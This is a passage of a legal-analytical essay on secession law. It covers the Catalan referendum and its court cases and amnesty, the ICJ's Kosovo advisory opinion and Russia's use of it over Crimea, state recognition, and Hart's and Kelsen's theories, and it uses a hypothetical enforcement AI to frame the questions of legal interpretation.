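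In the December 2017 election, held under direct rule, pro-independence parties again won a majority of seats, with about the same share of the vote as in 2015. The court had settled what Spanish law required, but roughly half of Catalan voters still backed parties that had refused to accept its ruling.

### Police under two governments

Among the police, the Mossos d'Esquadra, Catalonia's own force, faced the hardest choice. They answered to a Catalan government that wanted the vote to go ahead, but Spanish law also required them to carry out judges' orders. On 27 September, a judge of Catalonia's high court ordered all three police forces to close the polling stations and seize the voting material, and to do so without disturbing the normal life of the community.

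The Mossos' chief, Josep Lluís Trapero, sent pairs of officers to most polling stations. When officers found a crowd in front of the door, they usually recorded it and did not force their way in. National prosecutors saw this as a plan to let the vote happen while appearing to obey orders. They first charged Trapero with rebellion, but by the end of the trial they were seeking ten years in prison for sedition or, alternatively, a conviction for disobedience.

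Trapero's defence was that he had accepted the court's authority throughout. He and his commanders had met the Catalan president, Puigdemont, on 28 September, warned him that the vote could lead to violence and urged him to call it off. Trapero had also prepared a plan to arrest Puigdemont and his ministers if a judge asked for it, and on the day of the declaration he told the judicial authorities that he was ready. In October 2020 the National High Court acquitted him by two votes to one. The majority found no evidence that he had conspired with the Catalan government, and accepted that using force to clear peaceful crowds could have done more harm than the voting itself. The judge's order had also required the police to keep the peace. The dissenting judge would have convicted him of sedition.

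Trapero's case is more relevant to an enforcement AI than any of the politicians' trials. He knew whose orders to follow and that the referendum had no legal basis. He still had to decide how much force to use against people sitting in the doorway of a school, and the order's instructions on that point conflicted. The AI's standing rule would not have helped him. It protects "a lawfully withdrawing member", which Catalonia plainly was not under Spanish law, and it doesn't cover how to coerce a member whose exit is unlawful.

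The other course would not have been safe for him either. Judges in Catalonia investigated dozens of national officers for the force they had used that day. The Catalan National Assembly, which campaigns for independence, complains that courts later applied the amnesty quickly to police officers while denying it to the main political leaders.

### Different courts, different questions

Spain's Supreme Court tried twelve Catalan leaders, though not Puigdemont, who had fled to Belgium. In October 2019 it acquitted them of rebellion, which in Spanish law requires violence that serves to overturn the constitutional order. The judges found that there had been some violence but that it could never have brought about independence. They thought the leaders had known this and had promised a new state mainly to push the Spanish government into negotiating. If the judges were right, it is doubtful whether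 Catalonia was "withdrawing" at all.

The court convicted nine of the twelve defendants of sedition, an offence against public order, and sentenced them to between nine and thirteen years in prison. It based these convictions on the crowds that hemmed in court officials during a search in Barcelona on 20 September and those that blocked the police on 1 October. It also convicted four of the nine, including the former vice-president Oriol Junqueras, of misusing public funds. It fined the other three defendants for disobedience.

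The sedition convictions drew the most serious criticism. Spanish law defined sedition as a "public and tumultuous uprising" to stop the authorities from enforcing the law. José Luis Martí, a Spanish legal philosopher, objected in Verfassungsblog's *An Exotic Right* (2019) that nobody knew exactly what "tumultuous" meant, and that judges should read a vague criminal law narrowly. In 2011 protesters had occupied squares across Spain and refused to move, and no prosecutor had called that sedition. The court had distinguished such cases by requiring an uprising to be massive, widespread and strategically planned, a test Martí thought it had tailored to the defendants. He agreed that all twelve defendants had disobeyed the Constitutional Court, which had personally ordered them to stop the referendum, but the penalty for disobedience was a fine and a short ban from office.

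Pablo de Lora, replying in a comment on the same Verfassungsblog post, compared the sit-ins to people blocking the doors of the University of Alabama to keep out its first Black students. Nobody would have thought that protest had to be allowed to succeed because it was peaceful. In his view, the referendum would have denied other Spaniards a say in their country's future and turned many Catalans into foreigners. This is a good argument for letting the police clear the doorways, but a much weaker one for imprisoning the people who organised the crowd for a decade. Martí's case is stronger on the prison sentences.

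German judges had already considered the charge of rebellion. Police in northern Germany arrested Puigdemont in March 2018 on a Spanish warrant, and the regional high court in Schleswig had to decide whether his conduct would also have been a crime in Germany. The nearest German offence is high treason, which requires enough force to bend the will of the state, and the court found that the clashes on 1 October fell far short of this. In July it refused to extradite him for rebellion but agreed to extradite him for misuse of public funds. Spain's investigating judge, Pablo Llarena, then withdrew the warrant, because he could have tried Puigdemont only for the lesser offence. The Schleswig court had not considered whether the referendum was lawful, though independence supporters celebrated its decision as a vindication. Its answer on rebellion was close to the one that Spain's own Supreme Court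 gave a year later.

Two international bodies disagreed more directly. In 2019 the United Nations Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, a panel of independent experts, concluded that Spain had arbitrarily detained several of the leaders for exercising their freedoms of expression, assembly and political participation, and called for their release. Spain rejected the finding, which was not binding. In November 2025 the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind Spain, found that Spain had not violated the rights of Junqueras and two others by holding them before trial. In 2019 the same court had dismissed a complaint by Catalan members of parliament about the Constitutional Court's suspension of a sitting called to discuss the referendum result. It thought the suspension was justified to protect the constitutional order.

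An AI could easily mishandle this record by counting verdicts for and against Catalonia, because most of them answered different questions. The Constitutional Court decided whether a region could call the vote. The Supreme Court decided whether organising it was a crime, and the court in Schleswig decided whether it would have been a comparable crime in Germany. The Working Group and the court in Strasbourg reached opposite conclusions about the same detentions, but neither was asked whether Catalonia had a right to leave, and no court mentioned here held that it had.

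### Pardons, repeal and amnesty

In June 2021 Spain's government pardoned the nine prisoners, against the Supreme Court's advice, but left their bans from public office in place. Parliament abolished the offence of sedition with effect from January 2023. The Supreme Court then revised the sentences and kept the bans on the four whom it had also convicted of misusing public funds. According to a court order (Tribunal Supremo, 2024), those bans end in July 2030 for two of the four and in July and October 2031 for the other two.

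The amnesty law of June 2024 went further and cancelled liability for acts connected with the independence movement between November 2011 and November 2023. Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist prime minister, had needed the votes of Catalan parties to stay in office, and The Brussels Times' *Spain's Supreme Court clears Catalan separatist Carles Puigdemont* (2026) describes the law as a political concession made in return for their support. In its appeal against the law, which the Tribunal Constitucional (2025) summarised, the conservative People's Party argued that almost everyone had considered an amnesty unconstitutional until the election of July 2023. Sánchez's own government had called an amnesty unconstitutional when it granted the pardons.

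Spain's constitution forbids general pardons but does not mention amnesties. Opponents of the amnesty law argued that the constitution must therefore also forbid amnesties, which go further than pardons. In judgment 137/2025, issued in June 2025, the Constitutional Court upheld all but two provisions of the law, reasoning that parliament may do what the constitution does not prohibit. *La «desnormativización» de la Constitución*, a commentary on the judgment, objects that the court never properly answered the challengers and in effect revived parliamentary sovereignty, the idea that a legislature can do as it likes. The criticism has some force, because the same court had insisted for years that the Catalan parliament could not do something merely because the constitution did not prohibit it. But the two cases differ, because the constitution assigns sovereignty and the amending power to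 bodies other than the Catalan parliament, whereas it gives the power to make criminal law to the Spanish parliament, which passed the amnesty.

The law covered misuse of public funds unless the person had sought personal enrichment. In July 2024 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to the four leaders, reasoning that they had benefited financially by spending public money on the referendum instead of their own. On that reading, the exception would exclude most misuse of public funds from the law, because any politician who funds an unlawful project from the budget avoids paying for it personally. The court also suggested that the referendum might have affected the European Union's financial interests.

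The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that second argument in July 2026. According to its *EU law does not preclude the Spanish amnesty law* (2026), a possible fall in national income after a secession is not enough to establish harm to the Union's finances. The court left the decision to grant an amnesty to the member states. It objected only to the law's two-month deadline for ending cases, which Spanish courts must set aside if it would force them to decide before the EU court answers their questions. By the time of the ruling, Spanish courts had granted the amnesty to more than 300 of an estimated 1,600 eligible people, according to figures from the Catalan group Òmnium cited by the reporter Joan Faus.

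On 6 October 2026 the Constitutional Court also rejected the argument about personal benefit. Catalan News' *Spain's Constitutional Court backs amnesty for Catalan leaders* (2026) reports that the judges split seven to five in an appeal by the former minister Dolors Bassa. Two weeks later the Supreme Court lifted the four bans, but it accused the Constitutional Court of "unnecessary grandiloquence" and of intruding on its jurisdiction, according to Catalan News' *Supreme Court grants amnesty to independence leaders Junqueras, Turull, Romeva, and Bassa* (2026). Judge Llarena wrote that he disagreed with the ruling's arguments but had to apply the amnesty. He closed his investigation of Puigdemont on 3 November, and the Supreme Court confirmed this on 23 November. Puigdemont has announced that he will return to Spain on 12 December, according to RTVE's *Puigdemont regresará a España el 12 de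 diciembre tras la amnistía* (2026).

Llarena deferred to another court, acting on its reading of the law while openly rejecting it. The Supreme Court did this in 2026 after a ruling that two more judges could have reversed, whereas the Catalan parliament had refused to defer in 2017 even though the Constitutional Court was unanimous. For two years before the 2026 ruling, an enforcement AI at the Spanish border would have faced both an amnesty law that required courts to lift arrest warrants and a Supreme Court that kept Puigdemont's in force. Even if the AI had found the Supreme Court's reading unconvincing, as a majority of the Constitutional Court eventually did, the warrant would still have been valid.

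## What did the International Court of Justice decide about Kosovo?

In 2010, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held by ten votes to four that Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia did not violate international law. It did not decide whether Kosovo had a right to leave or whether it had become a state. It also declined to say how far the right of self-determination extends. Spain's Constitutional Court rejected the Catalan parliament's appeal to that right in 2017.

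### From UN administration to independence

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, then part of Yugoslavia, and had a large ethnic Albanian majority. Serbia removed Kosovo's autonomy in 1989. In 1998 and 1999 Yugoslav and Serbian forces fought an Albanian guerrilla army there and drove hundreds of thousands of civilians from their homes. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks in 1999, until Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces. The UN Security Council had not authorised the bombing.

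On 10 June 1999 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1244, which put Kosovo under UN administration but reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty and territorial integrity. The UN administration created an elected assembly and a government, known as the Provisional Institutions of Self-Government. In 2001 the Secretary-General's special representative issued a Constitutional Framework that gave these institutions their powers but kept foreign relations under the special representative's control.

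Talks on Kosovo's final status began in 2006. In March 2007 the UN's envoy, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, reported that more talks would not produce an agreement and recommended independence under international supervision. The Security Council never endorsed his plan, because Russia opposed it. Another round of talks failed in December. On 17 February 2008, 109 of the assembly's 120 members met with Kosovo's president and declared independence. The ten Serb members and one member from the Gorani minority stayed away.

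Serbia then proposed that the UN General Assembly ask the court whether the declaration was "in accordance with international law". The Assembly agreed by 77 votes to 6, with 74 abstentions. Bennouna (2010) wrote in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Bennouna* that Serbia saw the request as the only way left to challenge the declaration. The title of an article by Jusic (2025), *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Kosovo as a Tool of Costly Counter-Secession*, describes the strategy well. Advisory opinions are not binding, and according to Bennouna all the main parties had already announced that this one would not change their positions.

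### The question the judges answered

Five of the fourteen judges thought the court should not reply, because Kosovo was the Security Council's responsibility and the Council had not asked for advice. One of the five, Kenneth Keith, nevertheless agreed with the majority about the declaration, so the final vote was ten to four.

The International Court of Justice called the question "narrow and specific" and considered only whether international law prohibited Kosovo's declaration of independence. The judges contrasted this with the question Canada's Supreme Court answered in 1998, whether Quebec had a right to secede. They observed that an act may violate no rule without being the exercise of a right.

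This first step largely decided the case. If the judges had looked for a right to secede, they would have had to say whether the Kosovo Albanians were a people, whether a people outside a colony can ever secede, and whether Serbia's past conduct was bad enough to justify secession. The judges noted that the participating states held "radically different views" on such matters. Serbia had drafted the question, and it would probably have done better to ask about a right to secede.

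### Why international law did not forbid the declaration

The judges first looked at the many declarations of independence issued in the eighteenth, nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, often against fierce opposition from the state being left. Some produced new states and others did not, but governments in general had not treated the act of declaring independence as a breach of international law. Colonial peoples later gained a right to independence, and the judges found no sign that a ban on declaring it had developed for anybody else.

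Several governments argued that the principle of territorial integrity implied a ban on unilateral declarations of independence. The court replied that the principle is "confined to the sphere of relations between States". It relied on the UN Charter, which forbids member states to use force against one another's territory, and on later declarations that impose similar duties on states. On this reading, France would violate Serbia's territorial integrity by seizing part of Serbia, but an assembly in Pristina would not do so by declaring independence. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Koroma* (2010), Koroma held that respect for territorial integrity rules out a unilateral declaration.

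The majority's reading also has a drawback for secessionists. *Territorial Integrity Narrowly Interpreted* (2011) points out that the Charter's ban on force likewise applies only between states. A group that is not yet a state therefore cannot invoke the ban against the government it is leaving, though human rights law still limits what that government may do. If M is part of a federal state, the reasoning that lets its assembly declare independence also leaves it without the Charter's protection from U.

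The Security Council had condemned some declarations of independence, including those of Southern Rhodesia in 1965, northern Cyprus in 1983 and Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serb republic, in the early 1990s. The judges explained that those declarations were unlawful because they were connected with unlawful force or other grave breaches of international law, not because they were unilateral. The Council had never made such a finding about Kosovo, and the judges inferred that there was no general ban on unilateral declarations. This reasoning helped Kosovo, but it also gave the Council's supporters an exception to cite, for declarations connected with such breaches, when Russia later invoked the opinion.

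### Who declared independence?

The Court also had to consider Resolution 1244 and the Constitutional Framework, which applied to Kosovo alongside general international law. If the Provisional Institutions had declared independence, they would have had to show that the Framework allowed it, and it plainly did not. The special representative had earlier rejected their assembly's steps towards independence as beyond its powers.

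In its question, the General Assembly attributed the declaration of independence to the Provisional Institutions. The judges decided that they were free to check this, and concluded that the people who made the declaration had acted together "as representatives of the people of Kosovo", outside the interim administration.

Some of the evidence supported the view that the declaration was not an act of the assembly. The declaration begins "We, the democratically-elected leaders of our people", whereas the assembly's acts were in the third person. Everyone present signed it, including the president, who was not a member of the assembly. It was written on two sheets of papyrus, and nobody sent it to the special representative for publication in the official gazette. The original Albanian text does not mention the assembly, although the translations supplied to the court did. The special representative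 did not annul the declaration, which the judges took as a sign that he did not regard it as an act of the assembly.

Other evidence suggested that the declaration was an act of the assembly. When the assembly's president and the prime minister opened the meeting, both referred to the assembly and the Constitutional Framework. The Secretary-General's next report to the Security Council described the declaration as the assembly's work. The judges discounted the report because it was a routine update, not a legal analysis. Vice-President Tomka (2010), in *Declaration of Judge Tomka, Vice President*, thought the majority's conclusion had no basis in the facts.

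The critics also attacked the reasoning. Koroma objected that any group could escape rules aimed at it by claiming to have reorganised under another name. Bennouna wrote that, on this logic, one could avoid having to obey the law simply by becoming an outlaw. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 July 2010* (2010) records Judge Leonid Skotnikov's similar complaint that the majority never explained the difference between acting outside a legal order and violating it. Bernardo Sepúlveda-Amor, who voted with the majority, also believed that the assembly had issued the declaration, so five of the fourteen judges rejected the finding that it had not.

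The objection is a good one, because members of an elected assembly do not normally escape their legal duties by signing a document in a different style. The majority might answer that every declaration of independence tries to leave a legal order, so the old order's rules about who may do what are the wrong test. That would be true of most revolutions, but the Framework got its authority from a binding Security Council resolution.

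*Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2010) reached the same result by a better route. Yusuf argued that the Framework was Kosovo's domestic law, even though the UN had issued it. An assembly that exceeded its powers would then have broken domestic law, which the court had not been asked about, so on his view it did not matter for this purpose who had signed the declaration.

An AI checking M's declaration would face the same difficulty. Suppose M's parliament has no power to declare independence, and its members meet elsewhere and declare it as "the representatives of the people". An AI that identified authors by the office they hold would probably treat this as an unlawful act of parliament. To follow the court's approach, the AI would have to study the wording, the signatures and the reactions of other officials, and M's lawyers could arrange all of these in advance.

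### What Resolution 1244 left open

The judges still had to decide whether Resolution 1244 itself barred the declaration. They found that it did not, for two reasons. The first was that the Security Council had set up an interim administration without fixing Kosovo's final status. The Council could set conditions when it wanted to, as it did nineteen days after Resolution 1244, when a resolution on Cyprus insisted on a settlement that preserved a single sovereign state.

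The judges' other reason was that the Council had not directed any prohibition at the people who declared independence. In three resolutions of 1998, it had made demands of the Kosovo Albanian leadership by name. In Resolution 1244, it mostly addressed UN member states and UN bodies, though it also made some demands of others, such as that armed Albanian groups disarm. The resolution mentioned a "political settlement", but the judges thought the phrase could be read in several ways and noted that it appeared in a list of the UN administration's duties.

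Koroma read the same text very differently. The Council had reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity and promised Kosovo substantial autonomy "within the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia". He argued that a settlement means something the parties negotiate. He also noted that the six governments most involved in the talks, including the United States and Russia, had issued principles for the talks that called any unilateral solution unacceptable. Skotnikov said the majority had found a "giant loophole" in the resolution. He reasoned that talks would be pointless if one side could end them by announcing its preferred result.

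Koroma and Skotnikov explain better what the Council expected in 1999, though the majority explains better what it prohibited. Even the majority called the language "at best ambiguous". That ambiguity favoured Kosovo only because the judges were looking for a prohibition, and it would have counted against Kosovo if they had been looking for permission.

The enforcement AI's standing rule contains the same choice, because its drafters did not say whether "lawfully" means that no rule forbids M's exit or that some rule allows it. Unclear texts will usually protect M under the first reading and leave M exposed to the freeze under the second.

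### "Not prohibited" and "permitted"

Judge Simma voted with the majority but criticised its method in *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010). He called the approach "an old, tired view of international law" and traced it to the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the court's predecessor held that restrictions on states' independence cannot be presumed. Lawyers have since summarised this as the principle that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit.

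Simma mainly objected that the majority had treated "in accordance with" as if it meant "not in violation of". Under international law, an act might be merely tolerated, permitted, or even desirable, and the majority's method could not distinguish these. He pointed out that the court's answer would have been exactly the same if Kosovo had held an undoubted right to independence.

He also distinguished the law being silent from its being unclear. Judges sometimes cannot answer a question because the law is unclear. But international law may deliberately leave a matter unregulated, and then "the law does not regulate this" is a definite answer. That could be true of M's declaration. If so, an AI would be wrong to report that the law was indeterminate. It would also be wrong to report that M had a right to leave, since the law's toleration gives M at most what Hohfeld called a liberty.

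The majority can fairly reply that it found only that the declaration did not violate international law, not that it was permitted, and that it explicitly warned that this was different from exercising a right. A court also takes a risk when it goes beyond the question it was asked, especially when governments disagree as sharply as they did here. Simma's criticism is more convincing as a prediction. He thought the narrow analysis was potentially misleading, and some separatists and governments later claimed that the judges had decided more than they had.

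### Remedial secession

Many of Kosovo's supporters had a more ambitious fallback argument, based on the doctrine of remedial secession. This doctrine holds that a gravely abused or excluded people may have a right to secede, a question the Canadian judges had left open. The doctrine's advocates often begin with the Åland Islands, whose Swedish-speaking inhabitants wanted to leave Finland after the First World War. A commission appointed by the League of Nations rejected their claim in 1921, but described separation as a last resort for a minority whose state could not or would not give it effective guarantees.

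The main modern text is the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the General Assembly adopted in 1970. The court regards it as reflecting customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. Its passage on self-determination ends with a safeguard clause. Under this clause, nothing in the passage authorises action that would break up a state that respects self-determination and so has "a government representing the whole people belonging to the territory". Supporters of remedial secession argue that a state therefore loses the clause's protection if it excludes or persecutes part of its people.

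Yusuf accepted that reading and defined the doctrine fairly precisely. Self-determination normally operates inside a state, through political participation, representation and freedom from discrimination. No ethnic group may secede simply because all its members want to. A claim to separate statehood may arise if the state denies a group these internal rights and also subjects it to persecution or grave violations of human rights. Yusuf would look for discrimination, persecution on racial or ethnic grounds, and denial of autonomy and access to government. A Security Council decision to intervene could strengthen the claim. Even then, the group must first exhaust every possible way of securing its rights within the state.

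He cited two bodies that had already applied similar tests. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had told claimants from Katanga, then in Zaire, to seek self-determination within the state, because they had shown neither sufficiently grave abuses nor exclusion from government. Canada's Supreme Court had found that Quebecers were not an oppressed people. Yusuf thought the court had enough evidence to apply such a test to Kosovo, but did not say what it should have concluded. Judge Antônio Cançado Trindade came closer to a conclusion, taking the view that self-determination applied to new cases of "systematic oppression, subjugation and tyranny". He also criticised his colleagues for passing quickly over the ethnic cleansing and other crimes of the 1990s.

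The reverse reading of the clause is not a strong argument by itself. If a lease provides that no tenant who pays on time may be evicted, it does not follow that anybody may evict a tenant who pays late, let alone that the neighbours may take over the flat. Similarly, the clause withholds a protection from abusive states but does not specify who gains a right, or which right. Supporters therefore need evidence that governments accept the doctrine as law.

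The Kosovo proceedings supplied a little evidence that states accept a right to remedial secession. Eleven states, including Germany and the Netherlands, supported it in their submissions, while others, including Serbia, China and Cyprus, rejected it. The judges noted that nearly all the participants who relied on a right to independence did so only as a secondary argument. The United States and the United Kingdom, two of Kosovo's most important supporters, rested their case on the absence of a prohibition. Eleven states are far too few to establish a general custom, particularly when others objected openly.

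Russia argued that Kosovo's declaration was unlawful, but accepted that the safeguard clause might allow secession in truly extreme circumstances, such as a state's armed attack that threatened the existence of the people concerned.

Timing was also a problem for Kosovo. The worst abuses took place before June 1999, and the declaration came almost nine years later, when Serbia had a different government and no control over most of Kosovo. Opponents could argue that nothing was left to remedy, while supporters could answer that the delay showed Kosovo's leaders had tried the alternatives, as Yusuf's test requires. Both arguments are reasonable, and the doctrine is too undeveloped to settle which is right.

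Hrnjaz (2020), of the University of Belgrade, found that the Kosovo case had not led states to change the formal sources of international law, but might still change how they behave when they decide about secession. He concluded that what Kosovo had started could not be undone. That seems about right. A cautious lawyer would not advise M to rely on remedial secession, and nothing in the facts given suggests that U has abused M's people. If it had, the AI would be judging how serious the abuses were while taking orders from the government that committed them.

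### How governments used the opinion

Serbia did not get the ruling it wanted and soon changed course. In September 2010, under pressure from the European Union, it agreed to a General Assembly resolution that acknowledged the opinion and welcomed an EU offer to host talks between Serbia and Kosovo. The talks produced several practical agreements, but Serbia still does not recognise Kosovo.

Koroma had predicted that the opinion would serve as a "guide and instruction manual for secessionist groups". Yusuf similarly worried that separatists would misread the court's silence as approval. The president of Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, promptly announced that the opinion confirmed his territory's right to self-determination, though the judges had avoided that issue.

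Crimea was the most important test of the Kosovo opinion. Armed men without insignia seized Crimea's parliament on 27 February 2014, as Russian forces were taking control of the peninsula. On 11 March the Crimean parliament and the Sevastopol city council adopted a declaration of independence that cited the opinion. The authorities held a referendum five days later and reported that about 97% had voted to join Russia. Russia recognised Crimea as a state on 17 March and annexed it the next day.

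Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, defended this in a speech on 18 March. He quoted the court's statements that the Security Council's practice implied no general prohibition on declarations of independence, and that general international law contained none. He also quoted the 2009 submission in which the United States argued that declarations may violate domestic law without violating international law. The quotations were broadly accurate, but the court drew its conclusion about the Council's practice immediately after explaining that a declaration is unlawful if it is connected with unlawful force.

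This exception is the main reply to Russia. Putin acknowledged in April 2014 that Russian soldiers had backed Crimea's local forces, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that Russia had effective control of Crimea from 27 February, twelve days before the declaration. Russia also cannot rely on the International Court of Justice's narrow view of territorial integrity, which exempted the people who declared Kosovo's independence because they were not a state. Russia is a state, so the principle binds it. Remedial secession would not have justified the annexation either, because UN human rights monitors reported in April 2014 that attacks on ethnic Russians in Ukraine had been neither widespread nor systematic.

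Russia's best reply is that force also played a part in Kosovo. NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Security Council's authorisation, and Kosovo would probably not have become independent in 2008 without the bombing. The judges did not discuss whether the bombing was lawful. The two cases still differ, because a UN administration with a binding mandate governed Kosovo for almost nine years between the bombing and the declaration, and no NATO country annexed it. That makes the connection with force much weaker, but the court never said how close the connection must be to make a declaration unlawful.

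Some Western replies were less careful. President Barack Obama said in Brussels that Kosovo had left Serbia only after a referendum organised in cooperation with the UN, but no such referendum took place. An AI that gave great weight to official statements would have accepted this false precedent as well as the other side's selective quotation.

On 27 March 2014 the General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to declare the Crimean referendum invalid and call on states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. Putin invoked the Kosovo opinion again in April 2022, this time for the Ukrainian regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. That October the Assembly voted 143 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to reject Russia's annexation of those and two other regions.

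### Who recognises Kosovo?

The court also declined to rule on other states' recognition of Kosovo. Most international lawyers hold the declaratory view that an entity becomes a state by meeting certain criteria, and that recognition merely acknowledges this. The usual criteria, from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, are a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to deal with other states. The rival constitutive view is that recognition helps to create the state. Recognition would then be what Hohfeld called an operative fact, whereas on the declaratory view it is closer to evidence.

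Under either view, recognising a state does not mean approving of how it seceded. A government may recognise a new state simply because the secession has become irreversible. It may also withhold recognition from an entity that meets every criterion for statehood. States have a duty not to recognise situations created by serious breaches of the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on aggression, which is why so few governments accept Russia's claim to Crimea.

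Sixty-nine states had recognised Kosovo when the court gave its opinion. After Syria did so in October 2025, Kosovo's government put the total at about 120. The United States recognises Kosovo, as do all EU members except Spain, Greece, Cyprus, Romania and Slovakia. Russia, China and India do not. Kosovo belongs to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank but not to the UN, where Russia could veto its admission.

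No neutral authority keeps an official count of the states that recognise Kosovo. Serbia has campaigned since 2017 for governments to withdraw their recognition, and says that 28 have done so. Kosovo's government disputes this. Some of the withdrawals consist of ambiguous diplomatic letters, and lawyers disagree about whether a state can take back recognition at all. The Montevideo Convention makes recognition irrevocable, but only a small group of states in the Americas are parties to it. Fewer than half of the UN's 193 members recognise Kosovo if all 28 withdrawals count, but a clear majority do if none count. An AI that used recognition by most UN members as its test of statehood would first have to decide which list of recognitions to accept.

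## Is the law unclear, or is it disputed whose law applies?

Courts that rule on secession have often given plain answers, so one could object that the law on leaving is seldom indeterminate. On this view, judges read the constitution and rule, and the losing side then denies that those judges, or that constitution, have any authority over it. M's court and U's court might agree on what every clause means and disagree only about whose constitution governs M.

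The objection fits Catalonia well, because the Catalan parliament passed a law meant to override the Spanish constitution. It also fits Lithuania in 1990, whose leaders argued that the Soviet Union had annexed their country illegally in 1940 and that Soviet law had never been valid there. It only partly fits Texas. The Supreme Court gave a plain answer in *Texas v. White*, but that was eight years after Texas seceded, and many secessionists had argued that the US Constitution itself let them leave.

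In other cases, the meaning of the law was itself unclear or disputed. In Alberta, the petitioner, the government and the First Nations all accepted the courts' authority and argued about what statutes and treaties required. The Scottish Government likewise let the UK Supreme Court decide whether a referendum bill "related to" the Union. Canada's judges deliberately left "a clear majority" undefined, and the International Court of Justice found some of the wording on Kosovo ambiguous.

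An AI needs to know whether the courts disagree about a clause they share or have each applied their own constitution. Legal research may show which court has misread a shared clause, but it might confirm both rulings if the constitutions differ. The AI should then report that the standing rule does not specify whose constitution counts, not that the law is indeterminate.

### Hart on divided officials

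Hart's idea of a rule of recognition explains why no further law settles such a conflict. A parking fine is valid because a council bylaw authorises it, and the bylaw is valid because an act of Parliament authorises the council to make it. The act is law because British judges and officials treat what Parliament enacts as law. This shared practice is the British rule of recognition. It exists as a matter of fact, like a custom, and is neither valid nor invalid because there is no higher rule to test it against. *The Rule of Recognition in Reconstruction* sets out Hart's two conditions for a legal system: officials must share a rule of recognition, and most of the population must obey the laws it identifies.

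Hart's example of officials disagreeing about the rule comes from South Africa in the 1950s. Parliament passed an act to remove Coloured voters from the common electoral roll, and the country's highest court held it invalid because Parliament had not followed the special procedure the constitution required. Parliament then made itself into a "High Court of Parliament", which reversed the ruling, and the judges held that this new court was invalid too. Hart observed that this could have continued indefinitely. Officials had no shared test for what counted as law on that point, though they went on handling contracts and burglaries as before.

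Hart thought a court can sometimes end such a dispute even if nobody had clearly given it the authority, as long as other officials go along with its ruling. "Here all that succeeds is success," he wrote. U's court might settle M's status this way if M's officials obeyed it, but if they didn't, M's court might settle it instead.

Hart also discussed colonies that gradually develop legal systems of their own. Whether a colony has done so is a question of fact about what its officials and residents do, even if the parent country's law still treats the territory as its own. If M's judges, police and tax officers all followed M's constitution, and most residents obeyed them, Hart would say that M had its own legal system, but he would not infer that M had left lawfully under U's constitution.

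### Kelsen on successful revolutions

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen also traced each law back to a higher one, but he ended the chain with a presupposed norm, which he called the basic norm, or *Grundnorm*. He argued that lawyers who treat a country's first constitution as binding must presuppose that people ought to follow it. They presuppose this only for a constitution that is by and large effective, meaning that officials apply it and people obey it.

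Kelsen defines a revolution as any change of constitution that the old constitution did not allow, whether or not it is violent. If the revolution fails, its leaders are guilty of treason under the old constitution. If it succeeds, the old constitution is no longer effective, and lawyers presuppose a new basic norm. Most of the old laws usually survive with the same content, but they are now valid because the new constitution keeps them in force.

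Judges have based decisions on this theory. On 7 October 1958 Pakistan's president, Iskandar Mirza, abolished the constitution and declared martial law. Twenty days later, in *State v. Dosso*, the Supreme Court relied on Kelsen to hold that his takeover had succeeded and so had created a new legal order. *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason* (Mahmud, 1994) points out that the court cited no evidence of success. The army commander, Ayub Khan, removed Mirza on the day of the ruling. In 1966 Uganda's High Court followed *Dosso* and upheld a constitution that the prime minister had introduced after seizing power. The Ugandan court did consider evidence, but mostly sworn statements from the new government's own officials.

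The obvious criticism is that this makes law depend on force. Kirkby's *Inventing Necessity* recounts that Claire Palley, a constitutional lawyer who wrote about Rhodesia, asked whether courts should also enforce the dictates of fascists or terrorists who seize power. Mahmud's survey of thirteen cases from former British territories suggests the worry is justified. The courts upheld every usurping regime that was in power at the time except one, in Nigeria. Ghana's Court of Appeal refused to rely on Kelsen in 1970, but the military government had already handed over power by then.

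Kelsen has a point that his critics need to answer, because many governments that everyone now accepts began with a coup or a revolution. A lawyer who held that an unlawful beginning could never be cured would have to treat much of the world's law as void. The better criticism, which Mahmud also makes, is that Kelsen offered a theory of what law is, not a rule for deciding cases. A historian can report that a new constitution became effective partly because judges applied it, but a judge who applies it *because* it is effective is treating as settled something that the judge is still helping to decide.

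### Rhodesia's judges

Judges faced this problem in Southern Rhodesia, a largely self-governing British colony whose government was elected almost entirely by its white minority. On 11 November 1965 the prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence and issued a new constitution. The British governor dismissed Smith and his ministers the same day. He told citizens not to further the aims of the illegal authorities, but told judges, police and civil servants to carry on with their normal tasks. Within a week Britain had declared the new constitution void and taken back the power to make laws for the colony. Smith's government ignored this and kept control.

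Daniel Madzimbamuto was already in prison. The government had detained him without trial on 6 November under emergency powers that were lawful at the time but lapsed after three months. Smith's government renewed them under its new constitution, and Madzimbamuto's wife asked the High Court to declare his detention unlawful. The judges held office under the colony's 1961 constitution, so they had to decide whether a regime that had overthrown that constitution could still imprison people.

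In September 1966 two judges held that both the new constitution and Smith's government were unlawful. They upheld the detention anyway, reasoning that this was the only effective government and that refusing to recognise anything it did would cause chaos. One of them, Lewis, would recognise only measures that a lawful government could have taken under the 1961 constitution.

When the appeal judges ruled in January 1968, most of them gave more weight to the regime's control. Two of the five held that it was already the lawful government for internal purposes. Chief Justice Hugh Beadle, with whom another judge broadly agreed, held that it was a government in fact but not yet in law. He explained that a regime is a government in fact if its control "seems" likely to continue, and a government in law if its control "is" likely to continue. Until the regime passed the second test, he held, it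 could do whatever its predecessor could have done under the 1961 constitution.

The fifth judge, John Fieldsend, replied that a court created by a constitution could not decide whether that constitution had disappeared. He would have upheld some of the regime's acts out of necessity, but only if they served the ordinary running of the country, did not defeat citizens' rights under the 1961 constitution and did not entrench the takeover. He resigned in March, after his colleagues refused to allow an appeal to London.

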